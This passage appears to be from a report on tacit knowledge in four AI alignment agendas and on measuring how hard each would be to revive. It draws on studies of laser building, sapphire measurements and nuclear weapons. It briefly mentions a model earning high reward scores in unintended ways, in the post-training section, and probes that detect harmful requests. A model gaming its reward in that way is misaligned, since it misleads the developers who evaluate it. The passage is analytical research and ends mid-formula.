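# Which AI alignment research agendas depend most on tacit knowledge, and which would be hardest to revive

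## Tacit and codified knowledge, and the four agendas compared

AI alignment research is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend, and to find out when they do not. It is divided into agendas, which are lines of research whose members share problems, methods and standards of success. Researchers in each agenda record part of what they know in papers, code and proofs. They leave the rest unwritten, including which experiment to try first, when to distrust a clean-looking result, and what a definition is for. If work on an agenda stopped, the written part would remain available, but the unwritten part would last only as long as the people who hold it remember it and can teach it.

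Sociologists of science use the term tacit knowledge for what researchers pass on through personal contact or practice and have not written down, or cannot. Codified knowledge is what a stranger can obtain without meeting the people who produced it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define explicit knowledge as knowledge that can be expressed in words or symbols, and so stored, copied and transferred by impersonal means. In alignment research, codified knowledge includes data, code, formal results and trained models as well as text. A trained model counts because a stranger can download and run it, even though it contains no instructions in words.

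### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (1962) had already explained the idea using the example of a cyclist, who keeps her balance without being able to explain how and may even hold a mistaken theory of it. She relies on many small muscular movements while she attends to the ride, and she rides worse if she attends to the movements themselves.

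Polanyi thought that intellectual skills have the same structure. A medical student can read about the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but this is useless until he learns to apply it at the bedside, and a taxonomist needs years of practice before she can reliably classify new insect specimens. Polanyi argued that people can teach such skills without being able to tell all they know, because every instruction leaves a gap that the pupil has to close by his own effort. In closing it, the pupil discovers something the teacher could not tell him. If that is right, instructions that look complete to their author can still be insufficient for a reader who has no teacher.

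### The sapphire measurements

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, by the sociologist Harry Collins (2001), is a case study of such a gap in laboratory work. The quality factor, or Q, of sapphire measures how long a crystal rings after it is struck. Physicists building gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, because a mirror that rings with a purer tone adds less noise to the signal. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, but before the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million.

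The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating with an electric field, switches the field off and watches the vibration fade. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the crystal look worse than it is, so a good measurement depends on the experimenter's skill at preventing leaks. Western physicists could not be sure that this skill explained the Russian numbers, because the Russians might have had special crystals from military work, or the numbers might have been wrong.

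In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading, but the Glasgow physicists came away convinced that the Russian results were real because they had seen how carefully the Russians worked. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind. The group spent three weeks on it, tried 20 different suspensions and never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to Moscow, Checkhov checked the laboratory notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had told them. They continued to trust him. In the summer of 1999 he brought another piece. The group worked on it for 90 hours over a week and in mid-June measured a Q above 100 million, a range that only Moscow had reported until then. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford,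 on American-grown sapphire and without a Russian present, which counts heavily against the theory of special crystals.

The changes were mostly in habits. The Glasgow group had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov halved the time and accepted a worse vacuum, since he could learn most of what he needed that way and save the best vacuum for a final measurement. He hung the crystal on a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate in sympathy and drain energy. He used fine Chinese silk where Glasgow had used steel piano wire. He greased the thread, sometimes by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow notebooks soon recorded whose grease was on which thread. Above all, he was patient. He kept making tiny changes for days before he believed a figure, while the Glasgow physicists would have accepted one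 after a morning of runs that agreed.

Part of this was already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues mentions a film of fat, "e.g., pork fat", where the thread touches the crystal, and includes a diagram with a short thread. But a reader could easily take the diagram for a schematic, and no words specify the right amount of fat. So the book did not make clear that these details mattered.

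The case has limits as evidence. Collins attributes only part of the 20-year delay to gaps in tacit knowledge, and he notes that in July 1999 an Australian group briefly mentioned its own replication, with tungsten wire. Glasgow succeeded through personal contact, but there may be other ways to succeed. Inferring tacit knowledge from failed replications therefore requires care.

### Five kinds, and how a craft becomes routine

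Collins identifies five kinds of knowledge that people pass to each other on such visits, and it is easy to imagine an example of each in alignment research.

Concealed knowledge is what the original researchers keep to themselves or a journal has no room to print. For example, a company might publish its method for training a model on human ratings but leave out which raters it dismissed and why.

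Mismatched salience arises because a hard experiment has an indefinite number of variables that might matter, and the team that ran it and the team repeating it attend to different ones. Suppose one team stages debates between AI systems and reports every instruction it gave the human judges. Another team copies the instructions but fails to reproduce the result because its judges skim the transcripts. Neither team thinks to mention reading time, which both take for granted.

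Passing on ostensive knowledge requires pointing, showing or touching. For example, an interpretability researcher might scroll through passages of text that activate one part of a neural network and tell a newcomer which passages show a real pattern and which only seem to. The newcomer might learn to tell the difference in an afternoon at the same screen, but would learn very little from a written description.

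An expert passes on unrecognized knowledge when a visitor picks up one of the expert's habits and neither of them realizes that it matters. For example, an engineer might always sort his training examples by length for convenience, not knowing that his training runs would fail if he stopped.

Uncognized knowledge is the most contentious kind. People form acceptable sentences in their native language without knowing how, an ability they acquire only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. A hypothetical example in alignment is a mathematician who senses that a proposed definition of trust is wrong well before she finds a counterexample, and whose students slowly learn to sense such errors too. Collins found no such knowledge passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the broad language of physics.

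A craft need not remain a craft, and Collins describes four ways in which a difficult procedure becomes routine:

1. Researchers meet, and what was not obvious becomes obvious. This deals with concealed knowledge, mismatched salience and ostensive knowledge.
2. The science advances, so that researchers recognize what they had been doing unawares and can explain it to people they have never met.
3. Contact spreads the knowledge through the whole community while it is still tacit. More and more people can do the thing, though none of them can set it out.
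4. Someone packages the procedure in a mechanical or "turnkey" form, and the user no longer needs the skill.

If an agenda might stop, better science and good packaging preserve its knowledge better than spreading a skill through a community does. Better science leaves an explanation and good packaging leaves a tool, and a stranger can pick up either one later. While everybody in a community has a skill, it looks routine and hardly worth a paragraph in a paper, so it is lost when they leave. An agenda could therefore feel mature to its own members and still be fragile.

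### Must any of it stay tacit?

Collins later came to think that he had been mixing different kinds of tacit knowledge together, and *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) divided them into three. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could in principle describe if they took the trouble. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language, and a cyclist draws on it when riding through traffic. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to two reviewers, put secrets and mismatched salience under the relational heading. He added that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to a learner, which is why he took so long to separate them.

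The somatic part can hardly matter much to people who work with keyboards and whiteboards, but the collective part may matter a good deal. In another example from gravitational-wave physics, Collins sent a small group of physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the accepted way of building detectors. One of them granted that it was professional, with clear figures and well-explained equations, but the group ignored it. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, list the reasons: the physicists had never heard of the author or the journal, something in the style was off, and the line of attack was long out of date. Hardly any of this is written down, and the judgments come from years of talk inside a closed group of experts. Someone who reopened an alignment agenda from its archive would have all the papers but would not know which ones the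 insiders had quietly stopped taking seriously.

Scholars disagree about whether any of this knowledge has to remain tacit. Polanyi took the most sweeping position. He held that all understanding is tacit, since even the most explicit statement depends on a reader who tacitly grasps how it bears on experience. Collins thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit. He says nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but he leaves open that some future genius may manage it. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offered what they called a skeptical economist's guide to this vocabulary and tried to give the terms "tacit" and "codified" a more coherent meaning.

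A different objection is that some of Collins's examples are not knowledge at all. His earliest case was the TEA laser, a 1970s design that worked only if a certain electrical lead was short. Physicists who copied a working machine mounted a heavy capacitor upside down just above the electrode, which made the lead short. Those who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made it long. Many of the successful copyists did not know that the length mattered. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks in what sense they knew anything about it, tacitly or otherwise. He thinks the short lead came from the way they copied the machine, and that Collins describes processes in the world more than anyone's knowledge of them.

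Thornton seems to have a point about the lead, but people can copy software in full. Someone who downloads a team's entire code repository gets the lucky default setting even if no one on the team knew it was lucky, while someone working only from the paper does not. Unrecognized knowledge may therefore survive better in alignment research than it did among laser builders, provided that researchers publish their working code and it still runs.

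The philosophical question can largely stay open when judging what would survive a stoppage. The Alignment Forum's *Tacit Knowledge* entry counts only what instruction cannot properly transmit. The wider definition, which also includes what nobody has written down yet, is more useful here because someone who inherits an archive lacks both kinds of knowledge equally. The difference matters while the experts are still available, since they can write up the second kind if they have the time and a reason, but can pass on the first only by training people. Collins and Thorne point out that the writing is never finished, because an active science keeps producing new relational knowledge at its frontier, so the newest work is always the least written down.

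### The four agendas

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network until its outputs are good, but nobody can tell how it produces an answer just by reading those numbers. Researchers typically feed chosen inputs to a model, record the activity inside it and guess what a component does, then alter or remove that component to see whether the outputs change as they predicted. They publish papers, many informal posts, software libraries and often the trained tools themselves, so an outsider can repeat much of the work on a public model.

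Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents are and how idealized ones would reason, decide and trust. One of its questions is how an agent could have good grounds to trust a successor more capable than itself. Researchers work much as pure mathematicians or philosophers do. They attempt proofs, search for counterexamples, and argue at length over whether a formal definition captures the intended concept. They record their work in theorems, papers and essays. A competent outsider can check a theorem without help, but it is less clear that she could recover the problem framing, meaning the shared sense of what the question is, why it matters and what would count as an answer.

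Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. Its best-known method is debate, in which two debaters argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers in this agenda spend much of their time running experiments. They choose questions whose answers they know and the judge does not, write the rules, recruit human judges or use a model as the judge, and then read transcripts to see how the judge went wrong. The work leaves behind protocols, instructions, transcripts, accuracy figures and some theory about which questions debate could settle.

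Reward modeling and post-training aim to make a model behave as intended after it has learned to predict text. People or other AI systems compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. Researchers train a reward model on these preferences to score outputs, then train the main model to earn high scores. Post-training is the broader term and covers everything done after the initial training on text, including shaping the model's character. The daily work consists of writing guidelines for raters, cleaning data, launching training runs and reading many samples, partly to catch the model earning high scores in unintended ways. Much of this work takes place inside AI companies, which publish some papers, data and models but keep much of the detail private. Concealed knowledge is therefore a bigger issue in this agenda than in the others.

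The sapphire case best fits interpretability and oversight, the two experimental agendas in the middle of this range of openness, because each has a procedure, a published account of it and habits that the account leaves out. It fits agent foundations rather badly. A proof involves no manual technique like greasing a suspension thread, and if the written record omits something, it is probably the reason anyone wanted the proof. A single test, such as whether outsiders can repeat a published result, could therefore make agent foundations look almost wholly codified and miss what someone reviving it would lack.

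### Decay and the cost of revival

An agenda is dormant when nobody is actively working on it. If a grant is lost or a team dissolves but people elsewhere carry on, the agenda is not dormant. Decay is the loss, during dormancy, of the ability to do the agenda's research. Revival is the agenda's return to producing new results. How fast or how far an agenda decays is a separate question from what reviving it would take, though the two are easily confused.

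Both questions come up in the study of nuclear weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the history of the bomb and its designers' recollections. It argues that if design work ceased, and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense have been uninvented. It adds that a country starting again would be doing something closer to reinvention than to copying. That does not establish how much work revival would take, but Foreign Policy in Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a warning by the disarmament analyst Christopher Ford that relearning weapons design after a long absence could be "terribly hard". Still, someone who reinvents a thing at least knows that it can exist. A physicist told Collins "Once you know it will go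 you can do it" about the helium-neon laser, which he said takes enormous patience to start and which nobody would believe in without having been told that it works.

The alignment agendas most likely to be forgotten may not be the most expensive to revive. If only a handful of people hold the problem framings of agent foundations, those framings could be lost within a few years of the last seminar. Yet a revival would need only a few able people with time to think, and no laboratory. Post-training skills seem more likely to survive, because companies need them for their products and many people would go on using them even if alignment researchers stopped. But restarting the research at full scale would mean paying for computing power, raters and access to a strong model. These are first impressions, and counting the people who hold each skill could show that either is wrong.

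The sapphire story also suggests that revival is easier when people trust the old result and know how hard the work is. The Glasgow group kept going through a year of failures because they believed Moscow's numbers, and a group with less faith would have had good reason to stop. Knowing the difficulty tells a newcomer how long to persevere. Collins proposed that scientists routinely include a few lines on how many months and attempts the first success took and how many attempts a practiced team still needs. Such a note would take little effort to write, though it would be somewhat embarrassing.

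The Glasgow group had a further advantage that alignment researchers often lack. Mistakes in a Q measurement nearly always make the crystal look worse, so when the group finally saw a high reading, they could be fairly sure it was right. In interpretability, an account of what part of a neural network does can be neat and persuasive but still false. A team that revived interpretability from its papers might produce false accounts for a long time before anyone noticed that the team had not relearned how to tell good accounts from bad ones.

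## How to measure how tacit an agenda's knowledge is

Nobody can observe tacit knowledge directly. An assessor has to infer it from signs, such as strangers failing where insiders succeed, and each of these signs can have another cause. It is safer to take several measurements and see whether they agree. Five are practical for a research agenda, in this order:

1. Success at contact-free reproduction, which means repeating a result from public materials alone.
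2. The number of people who hold the skill.
3. The share of key decisions for which experts can state no rule.
4. The supervised time before a newcomer works independently.
5. Whether published materials still work today.

The reproduction attempt comes first because it needs people who have never spoken to the experts, and interviews would put them in contact. Counting the people who hold the knowledge comes next, since it shows the assessor whom to interview about decisions and training. The check on materials can come last, but somebody should repeat it every year or so while an agenda is dormant.

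### Contact-free reproduction

The assessor chooses a few results that the agenda's literature relies on, gives the public materials to competent outside groups, and counts how many obtain the results without asking anyone for help. She decides beforehand what will count as success and how long a group may try. She can also use past attempts, if she can find the failures as well as the successes. Published replications are a poor sample because groups that give up seldom write papers about it. Course projects and the public question pages of code repositories probably show more of the failures, although a group that gets an answer on those pages has had help.

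Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974) is the classic study of this kind. Collins traced how British physicists learned to build the TEA laser, the gas laser that people failed to build from the circuit diagram because it needed a short electrical lead. A Canadian defense laboratory had announced the laser early in 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories that had taught them. The laser made a good test case because it was small and fairly cheap, and anyone could see whether it worked.

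Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and they also failed. These two cases are perhaps the most telling, since the middlemen apparently had the information and lacked only experience building a laser.

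Teachers could also mislead in good faith. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of an electrode and gave the impression that it had to be machined very exactly, and a group that tried to comply could not make the electrodes at all. But another British laboratory filed the shape roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked.

The study does not give a success rate for groups working from paper alone, because Collins does not say how many tried. The laboratories that learned by contact can't be counted as failures, since some may never have tried to work from paper alone. An assessor who knows the number of attempts can put a limit on the rate.

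Suppose that six outside groups attempt contact-free reproduction and all fail. If each group has the same chance p of succeeding, and the groups work independently, the chance that all six fail is (1 − p)^6. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which six failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^6 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

So six failures rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 39%. They do not show that the materials are useless, because if one competent group in four could succeed, six failures in a row would still happen about 18% of the time. The upper bound is 63% after three failures and 14% after twenty, and it takes 29 to bring it below 10%. If one of the six groups succeeds, the bound rises to about 58%.

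Few alignment results are likely to attract 29 outside attempts, so an assessor's range will usually be wide. It is wider still if the groups are not independent. If six groups all fail because of the same broken software package, she learns little more than she would from one failure, which gives a bound of 95%.

### What else a failure, or a success, can mean

Outsiders in a small field have usually had some contact with the original team. They may have attended the same workshop or shared an office with a former intern, and any success they have then makes the knowledge look more codified than it is. Collins describes an American laboratory that set out to build a laser from an unusually detailed article, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. The laboratory first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from graphite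 instead of aluminum. A careless assessor would have recorded this as an attempt from published sources.

Asking people afterwards whom they learned from is unreliable. Collins quotes a theoretical physicist who said that many people forget within six months who suggested an idea to them. Each group should therefore keep a log of its contacts as it works, and the assessor can grade the attempt by the closest contact in the log, from none at all up to a visit. (An AI agent has no colleagues to telephone, though its training data may include the insiders' informal posts.)

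A failure may also mean that the original result was false. On a Cardiff University page about his work, Collins explains that the only direct measure of whether someone has performed an experiment skillfully is whether they get the right result. When scientists dispute what the right result is, they can go on blaming a failed replication on poor skill almost indefinitely. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress. The laser builders avoided it because they could easily tell whether a laser worked. It could be a serious problem for alignment researchers, since many of their results have no such obvious sign of success.

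An assessor can reduce the regress by running the test in two stages. The groups that failed without contact then spend time with the original team and try again. If they now succeed, they learned something from the visit that they had not learned from the paper. If they still fail, and the original team cannot repeat its own result on fresh data, the assessor should begin to doubt the result. With this method, the visitors might learn to make the same mistake as their hosts, so a check that neither side can influence, such as a hidden test set, would help.

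Even a success at the second stage could be due to secrecy rather than tacit knowledge. Nobody in Collins's study reported an outright refusal to let them visit, but some scientists showed visitors only part of the apparatus, or answered questions without volunteering anything. One scientist told Collins that he had "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". An outsider can't tell withheld knowledge from tacit knowledge, though a company could release withheld knowledge simply by publishing a file.

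A researcher can separate tacit knowledge from knowledge that is written down but private by asking someone who has the private files, but no experience of the work, to reproduce the result from those files alone. The United States ran something close to this experiment when it opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, in 1952. Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Livermore's designers had all the explicit knowledge of the first laboratory, Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed, and one didn't knock down the tower that held the device. However, the designers were deliberately trying new designs and materials, so the failures don't show whether the explicit knowledge was enough to reproduce what Los Alamos had already built.

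The Soviet bomb is a similarly mixed case. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recount that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet physicists set out to copy it and still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. But they also had to produce plutonium in a country the war had devastated, and nobody can say how much of the four years that took.

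### Counting the people who hold the skill

For the second measure, the assessor lists the skills the agenda needs and counts the people who could use each one tomorrow without help. The number can be very small even in a rich and important field. Mackenzie and Spinardi put the pool of fully experienced American weapons designers in 1995 at no more than a few dozen, and said it was shrinking fast as people retired. Dennis gives a figure of 50 for the height of the Cold War.

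These figures support the fear that the skill would be lost if design work paused. The sociologist Benjamin Sims replied that weapons knowledge was spread over many specialties and changed rather than vanished.

Even writers who stress tacit knowledge give some support to Sims's point about specialties. Dennis notes that the people who machined the materials and assembled the weapons also had tacit knowledge. A program could therefore fail for lack of a machinist even if it kept all its designers, and one that lost its designers could still retain many other skills. An assessor should count how many people hold each skill rather than give one number for the whole agenda.

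The claim that knowledge changed is harder to settle. Suppose that designers who learned from nuclear tests retire, and colleagues who learned from computer simulation replace them. The number of people with the old skill falls to zero, but the laboratory goes on working. If no one may carry out a test, it is uncertain whether the new skill does the old job. The assessor can at least record the successors separately, along with the tasks they have completed.

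People in neighboring fields may also hold some of an agenda's tacit knowledge. MacKenzie concedes in *Knowing Machines*, which contains a version of his study with Spinardi, that a new nuclear weapons program could draw tacit knowledge from civilian nuclear power and non-nuclear military work. Similarly, other machine learning engineers would still have an interpretability researcher's programming skills, though they might not have her sense of when to distrust an explanation.

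The best way to find the people who hold an agenda's tacit knowledge is to ask each one to name others. Collins found his seven laboratories this way, then checked the list in three other ways. A questionnaire to every physics department in the country turned up only three of the seven, research grant applications turned up four, and a search for papers citing the original articles turned up one. Counting authors in an alignment agenda could also miss people who hold the knowledge, and it could include people who appear on a paper but could not repeat the work.

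Software engineers have a related measure called the truck factor: the smallest number of people whose sudden departure (under a truck, in the original joke) would stall a project. A common way to compute it is to call a part of the project orphaned when everyone who knows it well has gone, and then to find the smallest group whose departure would orphan more than half of the parts. Here is an invented project with five contributors:

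| Part of the project | People who can maintain it alone |
|---|---|
| Data preparation | Ana |
| Model loading | Ana |
| Recording of activity | Ana, Chen |
| Training code | Ana, Ben |
| Evaluation scripts | Ana, Ben |
| Interpretation of results | Ben |
| Charts | Chen, Dina |
| Documentation | Dina, Eli |

If Ana leaves, two of the eight parts have no one left. No other single departure orphans more than one. If Ana and Ben both leave, five parts are orphaned, which is more than half, so the truck factor is two. With a different threshold, it would be one if losing any part would stall the project, or five if the project could continue until every part was orphaned. The assessor should state her threshold and preferably show the table.

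Data for such a table usually come from a code repository's change history, which records who typed what. The person who told Ben why his interpretation was wrong may not appear in it. The truck factor also gives a part that anyone could relearn from its comments the same weight as one that takes years to learn. More generally, a skill that few people hold is vulnerable but not necessarily tacit. Perhaps only Ana knows the data code because nobody else has needed to read it.

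### Decisions for which experts can state no rule

The third measure is to look for tacit knowledge in the work itself. The assessor uses notebooks, messages and records of abandoned runs to list the choices researchers had to make in a recent project. She asks whoever made each choice what rule they followed. If they offer one, she gives it to a competent outsider, along with what was known at the time, and checks whether the outsider makes the same choice.

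The last step is important because people readily invent rules for what they do by habit. Suppose a project contains 40 key decisions. The expert can state no rule for 14 of them, or 35%. He states a rule for the other 26, but in eight of those cases the outsider follows the rule and makes a different choice. Adding those eight brings the total to 22, or 55%. Both figures are worth reporting because the gap between them shows how far the expert overrates his explanations.

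MacKenzie and Spinardi relied partly on evidence of this sort. Besides histories of the wartime project and later national programs, they used interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of the weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. They discussed only unclassified matters, and asked about the process of designing weapons rather than the features of particular ones. Designers said that even their computer programs, which were 100,000 to a million lines long, all involved approximations, and that a prediction was pretty good if the actual explosive yield came within 25% of it. *Wasting Assets*, MacKenzie's 1997 article in the London Review of Books, adds that much of a designer's skill lay in a "feel" for when to rely on a simulation.

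Experts' accounts of their own judgment warrant some caution. The designers were speaking when a permanent test ban was in prospect. Many disliked the idea of certifying weapons without tests, so they had a reason to stress what the programs could not do. Researchers whose funding is at risk have a similar reason to say that nobody could replace them.

Experts can also underestimate the unwritten steps, particularly before the work has been done. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium there, but much came from practical problems that the physicists had expected to be simple. If experts judge an unwritten step to be trivial, they will leave it off the list of key decisions, and the measured share will be too low. Comparing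 two teams' lists for the same project would catch some of these omissions.

A survey would take less work. Zander and Kogut (1995), in *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, studied how the nature of a manufacturing skill affects how quickly it spreads to other plants and how quickly competitors copy it. Their measures included codifiability, roughly how far people can set the skill down in documents, and teachability, how easily they can train new workers in it. Kogut and Zander (2003), in *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation*, a reprint of a 1993 article, used three scales from the same questionnaire, for codifiability, teachability and complexity, each built from several questions. They applied these to 82 cases in which companies transferred abroad the ability to make one of 35 major Swedish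 innovations. The less codifiable and the harder to teach a technology was, the more likely the company was to transfer it to a wholly owned subsidiary instead of licensing it to another firm.

It is encouraging that people's ratings of their own knowledge predicted something their companies did. Alignment researchers could answer similar questions in an hour. But respondents can rate only the knowledge they are aware of, so the survey will miss a habit like the short lead on the laser. Agendas may also differ in what their members call "easy to teach", so survey scores are better for comparing skills within one agenda than for comparing agendas.

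### Time under supervision

The fourth measure is the time from a newcomer's arrival to her first independent project, meaning one that she chose, carried out and defended without a supervisor correcting it. Dennis says that the American laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. The astrophysicist already knows the physics when those ten years begin, so an assessor of an alignment agenda should also note what each newcomer could do on arrival. She can look for dates in the records of doctoral students, training programs and new hires.

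Much of the time newcomers take to become competent may have nothing to do with tacit knowledge, because they also read papers, wait for computing time and wait for somebody to trust them with a project. The ideal comparison is with a similar person who spends as long on the written materials but has no supervisor. If she does equally well, the supervision added little. Such people are scarce, and those who succeeded are easier to find than those who gave up. People who drop out of supervised training also tend to disappear from the records, which makes the training look faster than it is.

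A supervisor's first student usually takes more effort to teach than later ones. Kogut and Zander cite a 1977 study by the economist David Teece of 27 technology transfer projects, in which the cost of transfer ranged from 2% to 59% of the total. The cost fell with each further transfer of the same technology. An assessor should therefore record how many students a newcomer's supervisor had already taught.

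This measure also assumes that a supervisor exists. A skill that takes six months to learn from a supervisor might take much longer to recover without one.

### Whether the published materials still work

For the fifth measure, the assessor samples the agenda's published code, data sets and trained models, and tries to use each item on a clean machine within a time limit, perhaps a day per item. It helps to separate items she cannot obtain, items that will not run, and items that run but give different numbers from the paper. For a proof, the equivalent test is whether a competent reader can still find every definition and earlier result it depends on.

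Materials can fail without changing, because the things they depend on change. In *Wasting Assets*, MacKenzie compares this to a washing machine during a power cut. Blueprints of a nuclear weapon also become harder to use over time, because some components, especially high explosives, are very sensitive to how people make them, and production processes drift in ways that are hard to document. An experiment on a language model has the same weakness if it depends on a model that a company later withdraws.

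A good score here is little evidence about tacit knowledge by itself, because code may run for someone who has no idea which experiment to try next. A bad score may be due only to a change in a software library, which a programmer could fix in an afternoon. This measure is mainly useful for interpreting the first measure. If an outside group fails because the data have disappeared, its failure should not count as evidence of tacit knowledge.

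### A scoring sheet

No published assessment seems to apply all five measures to an alignment agenda. The measures come from different fields, and the evidence for alignment consists mostly of scattered pieces, such as attempts to repeat single results. The measures also suit some agendas better than others. Collins chose experimental physicists because their skills are visible in their apparatus, and he wrote that he did not then know how to directly study the development of theoretical concepts. For agent foundations, the interviews and the supervised time probably deserve more weight than reproduction.

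Adding the five results into a single score would hide these differences and equate a shortage of skilled people with a broken download link. The sheet needs a date because skills can become routine. Dennis recalls that PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, and that laboratories now buy a machine for it.

An assessor should fill in one sheet for each skill.

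**Agenda:** ____________ **Skill:** ____________ **Date:** ____________ **Assessor:** ____________

| Measure | What to record | Result | Other explanations to check | Confidence (low, medium, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact-free reproduction | Attempts, successes, closest contact in each log, 95% upper bound on the success rate if all failed | | False result; withheld details; hidden contact; shared software fault | |
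| People who hold the skill | Names, how the assessor found them, truck factor and its threshold | | Holders in neighboring fields; authors who could not repeat the work; lack of interest in learning the skill | |
| Decisions with no stated rule | Number of decisions, share with no rule, share after testing the stated rules | | Invented rules; decisions missing from the list; experts' interest in the answer | |
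| Supervised time | Months to first independent project, starting skills, number of earlier pupils | | Reading time; waiting time; dropouts missing from the records | |
| Working materials | Sample size, share that work, time limit, reason for each failure | | Minor software changes; withdrawn models; code that runs but nobody understands | |

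## Judgment and software tools in mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is probably the easiest of the four agendas for an outsider to start, because much of the material is public. But an outsider may not be able to tell a good result from a bad one.

Researchers have to decide how to divide a network into components before they can guess what a component does and test the guess. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that a failed test can mean either the guess or the division was wrong. Public software does much of the dividing and makes the tests quick to run, but researchers still have to decide whether to change the guess or the division when a test fails.

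### The published tools

TransformerLens, a widely used Python library, loads an open language model, records the numbers it computes as it runs, and lets a researcher edit, remove or replace them partway through. Neel Nanda, who now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote it after he left the AI company Anthropic and found the public tools frustrating. He based its main features on Garcon, a tool that Anthropic had built for its own researchers, and so made something similar available outside the company.

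Four other resources cover much of the remaining work:

- **SAELens** is a library for training and using sparse autoencoders, a technique explained below. The TransformerLens maintainers removed their own code for this in version 2.0 and moved its functions to SAELens.
- **nnsight** is a library that does a similar job to TransformerLens. It works directly on a model's original code.
- **Neuronpedia** is a website where a visitor can type a sentence and see which parts of a sparse autoencoder respond to it.
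- **Gemma Scope** is a collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma 2 models and released.

These tools need different kinds of upkeep. A library needs continual updates to work with new models, while a website needs funding for its servers. Gemma Scope is mostly a set of files, which should stay usable as long as people host them and the models they belong to. TransformerLens had a major release in April 2026. An assessor would have to test each of the other four, because the condition of one project doesn't indicate the condition of another.

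### Patching, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. All three main techniques work on these activations.

Activation patching tests whether a particular part of the model matters to an answer. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts and records the activations. She then runs the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the activations at one layer and token with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now prefers "Paris", that location carried information about the landmark. She can put a number on the effect:

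effect = (patched score − Colosseum score) / (Eiffel Tower score − Colosseum score)

If the score is the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome", and the three runs give 2.25, −3 and 4, the effect is 5.25 / 7, or 75%. The software does the arithmetic, but the researcher has to choose the pair of prompts, the score and the places to patch. She also has to know that when she disables one part of a model, other parts sometimes compensate, so a small effect does not prove that the part was unimportant.

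A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To detect harmful requests, a researcher collects activations x from prompts that she has labeled harmful or harmless. She then fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. Probes take little compute to train and are much older than mechanistic interpretability. But a probe will use anything that separates the two groups of prompts, including accidental differences in how she collected them.

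A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for concepts that nobody has labeled. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so reading them one at a time works badly. An SAE is a separate small network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

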